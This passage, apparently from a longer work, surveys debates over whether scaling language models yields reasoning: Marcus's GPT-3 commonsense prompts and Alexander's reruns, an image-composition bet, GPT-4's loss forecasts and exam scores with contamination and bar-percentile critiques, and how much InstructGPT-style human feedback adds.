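Even so, GPT-3 is not reliable. It got the grape juice story wrong in all four runs, by their marking, and a few failures like that are enough to make it unsuitable for giving medical advice.

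### Alexander's rerun

In June 2022 Alexander tried the old prompts on what he described as an advanced version of GPT-3. Of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, he counted five of the new answers as clearly right and two as arguable. The new model counted four cookies and had the person from Hamburg speak German, but its answer to another prompt still left a third of a litre of water in a broken bottle.

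Whether one of the arguable cases counts as a failure depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Marcus expected "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to end in "English", since Trenton is in New Jersey. The model produced "Spanish", followed by a description of a proud Latina. Alexander thought this was the better continuation, because Americans rarely tell one another that they speak fluent English. When he asked instead for the probable first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model produced "English".

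He then gave the new model the six prompts GPT-3 had failed and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In its answers, the table's legs came off, the person who drank the grape juice lived, and the cigarette ash tasted bitter. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit to court, but the answer earned half a mark because the lawyer was ready to apologize. The model got no marks for a story about buying Jack a toy top, in which Penny explains that Jack already has a top and "will like a bottom".

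Alexander saw a pattern in this. A critic lists things a model can't do and says they require real intelligence, a bigger model does them a year or two later, and the critic finds a new list. He thought this showed that none of the listed failures had depended on whatever the models were missing, but not that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

Davis and Marcus soon found a flaw in the method. Alexander had tested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so his score could go up but not down. Chance alone would also have produced some improvement. The table and lemonade prompts had each succeeded in one of two runs in 2020, so the same model would probably have "fixed" one or both in a few more runs.

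### Which model Alexander used

Alexander's argument was about size, but he called the new model only "bigger" and gave no figure. He almost certainly used text-davinci-002, the version that Davis and Marcus tested the same month. The answers he and they got to the bathing suit prompt began with the same 15 words, except that one had "attire for court" and the other "court attire".

OpenAI used more than scaling to make text-davinci-002. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that models trained with human help were now the default for its customers. According to OpenAI documentation cited in a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI later classed it as GPT-3.5, so the base model had changed as well.

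Alexander's rerun therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from scale. Much of it could have come from the answers written by people, for example if they taught the model to treat an odd story as a question that needs a sensible reply.

That possibility weakens Marcus's case too. In a comment on a statistics blog, Branwen argued that the small amount of human data mostly brings out answers the pretrained model already contained, as a good few-shot prompt does. If so, the 2020 model contained more of the relevant knowledge than its continuations suggested, and Marcus and Davis had partly measured how poorly it inferred their intent.

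Comparing GPT-2 with the original GPT-3 would be a better test of scale, because the two differed in little else. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a retest in which GPT-3 handled all the GPT-2 examples well. The writer had first told the model that it was talking to Stephen Hawking, who answers correctly even when the questions are silly. That makes the comparison less direct, but the result suggests that pretraining a larger model on more text had already fixed some of the failures on the first list. Marcus himself accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

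### The claim that staff had patched the answers

Some sceptics attributed the improvement to people OpenAI employed to correct embarrassing answers one at a time. The economist Gary Smith made this claim in March 2022, and the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed it on his blog in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022).

Smith asked GPT-3 whether he should use random numbers to grade his students. On March 18 it kept replying that there was no definitive answer, but on March 19 it answered no every time. He had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data, and he concluded that they were rewriting bad answers overnight. As further evidence, he noted that GPT-3 could still fail a slightly altered version of a question it now answered correctly. It now recommended a match over a bat for starting a campfire, but it still gave an evasive answer when the choice was between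 a match and a box.

Commenters found that Smith had apparently switched models without noticing. OpenAI's website offered two versions, and when commenters ran his questions on both, his March 18 answers resembled those of text-davinci-001 and his March 19 answers those of text-davinci-002. OpenAI told a reporter that it did not hire copywriters to edit generated answers. It did have contractors, but they had produced training data. Smith withdrew the claim, writing "I was mistaken."

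Alexander also checked whether OpenAI had added Marcus's famous examples by hand. He tried a similar prompt of his own alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign that it had.

Marcus raised a subtler version of the worry in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply to Alexander. He noted that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the published examples might have ended up in it. This could have happened without anyone cheating, because Marcus and Davis had put their prompts on the open web along with comments explaining the right answers. Alexander's similar prompts give some protection against this too, since a model that had only memorised the originals would tend to fail on the variations. But he did not publish a count of the results for those prompts.

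### The whole list, run again

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 of their old prompts on text-davinci-002, including those the 2020 model had got right. The new model succeeded on 40, or 50%, compared with 45% of the tests in 2020. With so few prompts, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

They found the new answers less bizarre and less likely to wander, but some had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three more join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. One of GPT-3's most impressive answers in 2020 was about a walker who daydreams past a bridge and ends up in a town mentioned in the directions as a warning. GPT-3's answer was that the walker had gone too far, while the 2022 model's answer was to keep going north.

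The comparison of 45% with 50% hides something, however. The 2020 figure combines the tests at temperature 0 with those at 0.7, while the 2022 tests were all at 0.7. Separating the results for the first 47 prompts on the list gives this:

| Model | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0 | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0.7 | 10 of 47 (21%) |
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | 0.7 | 20 of 47 (43%) |

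(The 2020 rows contain one prompt twice, because of a typing error, and the second row lacks another.)

At the same temperature, the success rate doubled, a much larger improvement than Davis and Marcus reported. But the 2022 model, text-davinci-002, still did worse than the 2020 model had at temperature 0, which is hard to explain if its reasoning had improved a great deal. A likelier explanation is that it was less random. Davis and Marcus noticed that its answers varied much less between runs, even at temperature 0.7. If fine-tuning had concentrated the probability on a few sensible continuations, the model would go wrong less often without being any better at working out where the walker was.

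This list, the largest of the three, offers only weak evidence of a big gain in reasoning between 2020 and 2022. Alexander's score of 4.5 out of 6 gives too favourable a picture.

### A bet on pictures

Alexander's essay began as a defence of a bet about images. In 2022 he had tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from written descriptions, but it kept mixing up the parts of his requests. He expected larger models to fix this, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor thought the mistakes showed that DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and offered to bet on it.

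They agreed on five prompts and gave the image models until June 2025. A model would get ten tries at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it produced at least one fully correct picture for three of the five. One prompt asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A picture with all of those things would still be wrong if, for example, the woman were holding the key.

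That is why the bet bears on compositionality, the ability to understand a whole through its parts and how they fit together. Someone who understands "a raven with a key" and "a woman with a raven" can understand any new arrangement of the three. Marcus and Davis had tried 14 prompts on DALL-E 2, and Marcus wrote that Alexander had run into the same difficulties.

Three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won it with pictures from Imagen, a Google system. Readers objected that the pictures did not quite match the prompts, and independent graders refused to call it a win. He withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images, met the terms.

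Alexander was right about the result, but it took nearly three years instead of a few months. He had also predicted that the winner would be a version of DALL-E that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". As with the text prompts, more than scale had changed, because GPT-4o had a different design. DALL-E 2 turns visual noise into a picture in repeated steps, while GPT-4o generates the image piece by piece within the language model.

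Marcus replied that five prompts do not establish compositionality, and the terms of the bet support him. Suppose a model gets a scene right in only one picture out of ten. The chance that at least one of its ten tries is correct is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

and the chance of managing this on at least three of the five prompts is about 77%. A model that got nine pictures in ten wrong would therefore have been the favourite to win. The terms tested whether a model could ever put such a scene together, which was a fair way to settle the disagreement with Vitor, but compositionality means being able to do it for any combination. There is a limit to how far this defence can go, though. If the objection is that such models can never get unusual combinations right except by luck, steady success on them would count against it, and Marcus would need to say how many prompts would be enough.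 He was still arguing with claims of general intelligence in *Nature* in 2026.

### What the lists could settle

Both sides used their lists to support conclusions about models that did not exist yet. A failure by GPT-2 shows that GPT-2 lacks an ability, but not that a model a hundred times larger will lack it too. Alexander made this point in a second essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. By an estimate he called irresponsible, the brain is about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and 100,000 times the size of GPT-2. He found it strange to conclude from two small systems, the larger of which reasons noticeably better, that no system of the kind will ever reason well.

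His own extrapolation also had a gap. He asked why, if one model answers 20% of reasoning questions and the next answers 40%, a later one shouldn't reach 100%. Scores could keep rising or level off, and two data points aren't enough to tell which will happen. He was close to 50-50 on whether scaling works this way.

Fixing a listed failure is limited evidence about intelligence. If a critic says that a task requires an explicit model of the world, and a system without one does the task reliably, the critic was wrong about the task but may still be right about intelligence. Alexander gave the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If a user said "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation, ELIZA would reply as if the conversation had just begun. A programmer could fix that in an afternoon without giving ELIZA any understanding.

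Marcus relied on this distinction in 2022, when he wrote that specific examples had improved but the general problems had not. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same design with more data, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many failures. They would have learned little from the bet anyway, because two experts with a day can find many failures whether a model is wrong half the time or once in a hundred attempts. Marcus even allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt and that making it fail might take three paragraphs instead of one, which would be a large improvement for anyone who wants to use the model.

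For a human comparison, Alexander gave Marcus's prompts to one five-year-old, who scored 73%. The newer GPT-3 scored 63% (5 points on the first nine prompts and 4.5 on the other six). Alexander argued that five-year-olds aren't missing a special component that adults have, so doing poorly on such questions doesn't prove that one is missing. One child is very little evidence, and earlier models had failed these questions, so they were harder on GPT-3 than a neutral set would have been.

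Unlike Marcus's offer, one of Alexander's forecasts included a human standard. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested that it might have to beat a ten-year-old. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered the title's question "Probably so."

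## GPT-4 in 2023: exam results and the claim of early general intelligence

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with broader evidence than Marcus's lists of prompts. The company published the model's scores on more than 30 tests written for people, and a prediction of the model's loss that it had made shortly after training began.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback, but it gives no figures for the model's size, data or computing power. OpenAI cited competition and safety for leaving them out. Nobody outside the company could tell what had changed besides scale, so GPT-4, unlike GPT-3, was not a clean test of scale.

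### Predicting the loss

A laboratory can tune a small model by trial and error, but a run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat. OpenAI wanted to know from small runs how the big one would turn out. Its researchers trained a series of models by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their losses:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

$C$ is computing power, and $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as $C$ grows. The constant $c$ is the floor that the loss approaches. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results. It measured the loss on internal computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed very close to the curve.

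The floor matters when a curve is extrapolated this far. Suppose the true loss is $1 + 2C^{-0.1}$, and someone unaware of the floor fits a pure power law that matches it at $C = 1$ and $C = 100$. The two curves stay within 1% of each other between those points, but at $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, which is 10,000 times the largest of the small runs, the true loss is 1.50 and the power law gives 1.29. So an accurate prediction over that distance is good evidence that OpenAI had the right shape of curve, at least for its own training methods and for text of this kind.

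### Predicting abilities

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a useful skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. The model writes a function in the language Python, and a program tests whether it works. Using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, the researchers found that the results roughly followed

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

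The left side is the average penalty over a set $P$ of problems. The penalty for each problem is minus the logarithm of the share of attempts that succeed, the same function used in the loss. If a model solves one problem in half its attempts and another in a tenth, the average is $(0.69 + 2.30)/2$, or about 1.5. As computing power grows, the average falls towards zero, which would mean that every attempt succeeds.

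The researchers sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded their predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

They left out the 15 hardest problems, though, and the formula covers only problems that every model in the series, including the smallest, solves at least once in many attempts. It can therefore forecast how reliable an existing ability will become, but not the arrival of abilities that the small models lack altogether, which matter most for general AI.

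In a test called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome, then judges whether the person was right to take it. A bet with good odds counts as a good decision even if it lost. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so a simple extrapolation from those models would have got even the direction of change wrong.

GPT-4 therefore supports the claim that loss keeps falling as predicted. It is much less useful for predicting when general AI will arrive, because a laboratory could estimate a model's loss from its budget but still had to guess what the model would be able to do. The forecasters who brought their dates forward after GPT-4 were reacting to its abilities rather than its loss.

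### The exams

OpenAI used past papers and practice exams, and did no training specifically for them. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained worked examples from a similar exam, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. Paid graders marked the formal essays. This selection shows the spread, with percentiles as OpenAI reported them:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
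| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 (about 10th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) | 43 (31st–33rd) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
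| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
| Leetcode, easy programming problems | 31 of 41 | 12 of 41 |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

GPT-4 scored in the top 1% in a biology olympiad but did badly in a school mathematics contest, a combination that would be unusual in a person. It scored 30 points on the AMC 10, which has 25 questions with five choices each. A right answer earns 6 points and a blank earns 1.5, so random guessing would also earn 30 on average, and a blank answer sheet would earn 37.5. On the AMC 12, which is for older pupils, GPT-4 scored 60. With so few questions, luck plays a large part in either result.

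GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 is an average from simulations of ten recent contests, in which OpenAI gave the model ten attempts at each problem. In about half the simulations it solved nothing, which counted as a rating of zero and pulled the average down. Its best single contest gave a rating of around 1,300.

GPT-4 generally did best on exams that reward wide knowledge and a few steps of reasoning, and worst on those where each problem needs a new idea. The LSAT is a partial exception, since it tests reasoning about short passages and requires no knowledge of law. On the Winogrande pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, compared with 77.7% for GPT-3 and 94% for humans. Most of this ability seems to have come from pretraining, because GPT-4 did almost equally well on the multiple-choice questions before it was trained on human feedback.

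GPT-4's lower loss brought broad gains, as proponents of scaling had predicted. But the gains were very uneven, and scores on some writing tests did not improve.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

To check for contamination, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random 50-character stretches, and searched the pretraining text for them. If any turned up, it counted the question as contaminated. OpenAI then rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It found very little difference between them.

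Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, thought this check was far too weak. They pointed out in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil, that the check would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence came from programming. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The engineer Horace He gave it ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and ten recent ones, and it solved all of the old ones and none of the new ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the old problems would be 1 in 184,756. Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before September 5, 2021, and none published after September 12. Harder new problems wouldn't explain this, because difficulty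 doesn't change that much in a week. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had at least partly memorised solutions. It doesn't undermine the published Codeforces rating, because OpenAI based that on recent contests, in which GPT-4 did badly. OpenAI used public material for most of the other exams, and nobody could separate those questions by date in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor thought some contamination likely but couldn't show how much it had raised the scores.

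OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-Bench had got into GPT-4's training data by accident, so it left that test out of its results. It also disclosed that it had deliberately added practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, to the pretraining data. GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM-8K is therefore not comparable with the few-shot scores of earlier models, and OpenAI advised readers to treat it as partly the result of training for the test.

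Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a test by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who changed a few details in a business school question and got a wrong answer from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. A reader tried the same question on GPT-4 several times and got a correct answer each time. This single question is weak evidence that GPT-4 depended less on familiar wording than GPT-3.5 did.

### The bar exam percentile

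Newspapers repeated GPT-4's bar exam result more than any other. Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. Half the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and other written tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the first half and 140 on the second, for a total of 298. The most common pass mark is 270. A separate paper on the same experiment reported a total of 297, which Tech Brew (2024) noted would still be enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

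The dispute was over the claim that this put GPT-4 in the top 10%. The examiners publish no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that it fits a chart from Illinois for the exam held in February. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. He recalculated the percentile against three other groups:

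| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th–48th | about 69th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the written half to match, so Martínez took 287.6 as the average total. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. If $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ the average, and $z$ the number of standard deviations between them, the standard deviation is

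$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

GPT-4's 298 is about 10 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it ahead of 62% of first-time candidates.

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* gives two percentiles for GPT-4 among candidates who passed, the 48th in its abstract and the 45th in its results. A rough check supports the lower part of that range. On the same assumptions, about 30% of first-time candidates score below 270 and fail. GPT-4 beats 62 of every 100 first-time candidates, including the 30 who fail, so it beats about 32 of the 70 who pass, or 46%.

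The researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He had reproduced their multiple-choice score but found several problems with their grading of the written half, so even the total of 298 is somewhat doubtful. He also says the multiple-choice questions were official ones that the examiners had put on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed that the bar exam was new and therefore safe from contamination. The questions weren't new, although being behind a paywall makes them less likely to be in the training data.

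The correction matters more for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers than for measuring progress. Among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 falls to about the 2nd percentile, so the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is still around 60 percentile points, compared with 80 in OpenAI's version. Martínez called that leap "undoubtedly impressive" in the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. He was worried about the written half of the exam, which is closer to a lawyer's daily work and where GPT-4 did much worse.

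Narayanan and Kapoor had a more basic objection, which would apply even if no question had leaked. A bar exam is a useful test of people because someone who can answer hundreds of legal questions from memory has probably learned to think about law. A language model has read so many similar questions that it can get by with much shallower reasoning. They concluded that its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new technology or a recent judgment. This is a good reason not to infer from the exam that GPT-4 could practise law, but it doesn't show how deep GPT-4's reasoning was.

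### An object on a table

None of these exams tested knowledge of how ordinary objects behave, which was the knowledge LeCun cared about most. He had made an unusually definite prediction about this in *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

LeCun argued that text contains only a tiny part of what anyone needs to know about the world. Everyone knows, for example, that if you push a table, an object sitting on it will move too. "That information is just not present in any text," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as "your GPT 5000". He compared the attempt to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down everyday facts by hand in the hope that common sense would emerge.

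GPT-3.5 correctly answered within the year that the object moves with the table, and GPT-4 did too. GPT-3.5 is the better test because it took in only text, while GPT-4 could also take in images and OpenAI did not describe GPT-4's training data.

LeCun's mistake was probably his premise about what text contains. Physics textbooks often describe a block resting on a moving cart, where friction carries the block along unless the cart accelerates too quickly. Novels describe cups on the tables of ships and trains. Writers rarely state the general rule, but learning it would help a model predict what happens to the cup.

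LeCun's defenders usually reply, as Marcus did about his own prompts, that a published example can end up in the training data. That is unlikely here, because the interview came out in 2022 and most of GPT-4's data ended in September 2021, although OpenAI added a small amount of later material. The reply also contradicts the original claim, since a model that learned the answer from a transcript of the interview would have learned it from text.

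The reply still holds in a more careful version, which is that a model might have learned this one fact about tables and still lack the general sense of physics that lets a child deal with any table, tray or sledge. Freethink described a puzzle that tests for this. You put a tomato and a carrot on a plate, turn the plate upside down to look for marks on the underside, turn it back, and count the vegetables on top. The answer is none, because they fell off when the plate was upside down. The model has to take the fall into account without being asked about it. In 2024, at the time of GPT-4o, language models often got questions like this wrong.

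On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun compared the amount of data used to train a language model with the amount a child takes in through sight. He estimated that a large model trains on about $2\times10^{13}$ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so roughly $10^{15}$ bytes have reached the child's brain through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the model's training text.

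Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry much more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that words are only an approximate record of what people perceive and imagine, and that most physical skill is never put into words. Both points are reasonable, and counting bytes can't decide between them, since an hour spent looking at a wall delivers 72 billion bytes but teaches a child almost nothing. The table example suggests that text contains some of the physics LeCun thought it lacked, though it can't show how much.

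### The claim of early general intelligence, and the tests in 2026

In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, claimed that an early version of GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, which the New York Times explained as the ability to do anything the human brain can do. The newspaper reported that outside experts could not check the claim because the researchers had used a more powerful version than the one released to the public. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that the work was a publicity pitch in the form of a research paper.

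By 2026 the exams in OpenAI's table had become too easy to show differences between the leading models. The improvement was greatest in competitive programming, where GPT-4 had been weakest. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, had a Codeforces rating of 2,727, against GPT-4's 392, though the two ratings come from different test procedures. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team managed. Memorised answers cannot explain results on new contest problems, but these later systems, like those behind the mathematical proofs of 2026, had learned from reward as well as from text.

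The table question stopped being a useful test long ago because its answer is now all over the web. In 2024 LeCun accepted that language models could pass the bar exam and asked why they still couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. Learning to drive and clearing the dinner table both test how quickly a machine picks up physical skills, which a written exam doesn't measure.

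## What human labels added: InstructGPT and GPT-4 before and after feedback

GPT-3 did well on many tests before OpenAI had trained it on any human feedback. People helped to train the later models that reached a wide public, so a sceptic can argue that human labels deserve much of the credit given to raw text. The evidence seems to conflict. In 2022, people preferred a small model trained with feedback to one over 100 times its size, but in 2023 feedback left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged.

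### How feedback training works

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage method that relied on about 40 contractors.

The contractors began by writing demonstrations. Given a request such as "Write a story about a wise frog", a contractor wrote the story. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations using ordinary supervised learning.

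In the second stage the model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate preference model, which gives any answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores sets the probability that a person would prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training uses the same penalty as next-token prediction, applied to the person's actual choice.

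The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and training raises

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the probability the current model gives that answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability the model gave it after the first stage. The subtracted term penalises the model for moving too far from its first-stage version. Without it, the model could learn to write answers that the preference model scores highly but people dislike, because the preference model only approximates people's judgments.

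| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Preference model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing; customers had written the prompts |

The contractors thus labelled about 46,000 prompts. That is within the range Ng gave in 2016 for a single photo tagger, but these labels covered stories, summaries, questions, brainstorming and much else.

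### The small model that people preferred

Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose requests had not been used in training. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They chose a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

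Feedback made the small InstructGPT much better at doing what people asked, but that doesn't mean it had more knowledge than the large model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, which is a sensible way to continue a web page that lists writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story, although over 96% of its feedback data was in English.

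A better prompt also brought out some of GPT-3's abilities. Two of the researchers held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for wording that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the winning prompt, GPT-3 lost to the large InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. Two equally good models would each win half the time, so the prompt removed about two fifths of InstructGPT's lead without changing GPT-3's weights.

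Reinforcement learning from human feedback also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage.

### GPT-4's exams before and after

OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of its exams on GPT-4 twice, once on the base model and once after human feedback. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15:

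| Multiple-choice exam | Base model | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Most of these changes in score probably mean little. The SAT Math section had 58 questions, so the drop there was three answers, and the drop in microeconomics was four answers out of 30. Chance also affected the scores, because GPT-4 wrote an explanation with some randomness before choosing each answer.

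This is good evidence that feedback didn't give GPT-4 the knowledge it needed for the exams. It is weaker evidence that labels in general contributed nothing, because the base model's training data already included the GSM-8K practice problems and some problems from MATH, another mathematics collection.

### Having an ability and showing it

The two results are consistent because a model can have an ability without using it when asked. GPT-3 could sometimes write a story, but it often failed to respond to a request for one by writing it. Feedback made the model follow such requests more reliably, and people noticed at once. In the exams, OpenAI's prompt had already largely gotten the model to answer as asked, which left less for feedback to change.

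OpenAI's published sample prompt for art history begins with the words "ANSWER KEY". It gives five questions, each with an explanation and the correct letter, and then the new question. Even a model that only continues documents will continue this one by explaining and answering. It can't write more questions instead, as GPT-3 did with the frog, and it only has to end on the right letter. A multiple-choice test like this measures whether the model can find the answer when the task is unmistakable. It mostly hides any difference in how well the model understands an ordinary request, organises an essay or keeps to the point.

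OpenAI did not publish the same comparison for written answers. It thought the comparison would be unfair to the base model, because the method OpenAI used to get those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. But the ability to follow instructions is useful to customers, and it may be most of what they are paying for.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines the distinction more exactly. Training elicits an ability if it only makes the model more reliable at something it could already do, and creates one if it lets the model do something it couldn't do before. Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can each have either effect, so knowing which method was used isn't enough to tell which effect it had.

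### How few labels are enough

InstructGPT's demonstrations, including a small set held back for checking, came to about 620,000 tokens. GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion, roughly 480,000 times as many. The rankings contain even less information than the demonstrations. If every prompt had nine answers, all the rankings together would fit in under 100 kilobytes, even allowing for ties. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

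Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how few human labels a model needs. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They took three quarters of the examples from web forums and how-to articles and wrote most of the rest. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts and judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%.

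Zhou and colleagues used this to argue for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which style to use with people. But their main evidence was a count of which answers people liked, and people can like an answer that is wrong.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM-8K. On new GSM-8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM-8K copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using Zhou and colleagues' method, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time and the GSM-8K copy's less than 1% of the time.

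Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors nearly vanished after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling over thousands more. They concluded that models don't learn all their abilities in pretraining. That may be right, but the same curve would appear if the model already had the skill and needed many examples to use it consistently.

A measure that Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed puts a number on this. They look for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use a particular model's weights. Any examples, prompts or changes to the weights count towards the program's length:

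$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ on } T \text{ using } \theta \ge \delta\,\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the score and $\theta$ the weights. A short program means that the model already held most of what the task required. For some of the tasks they tried, which were mathematics, translation and following instructions, 151 kilobytes were enough for a strong result. (They count only the finished program, so finding it may have taken far more data than that.)

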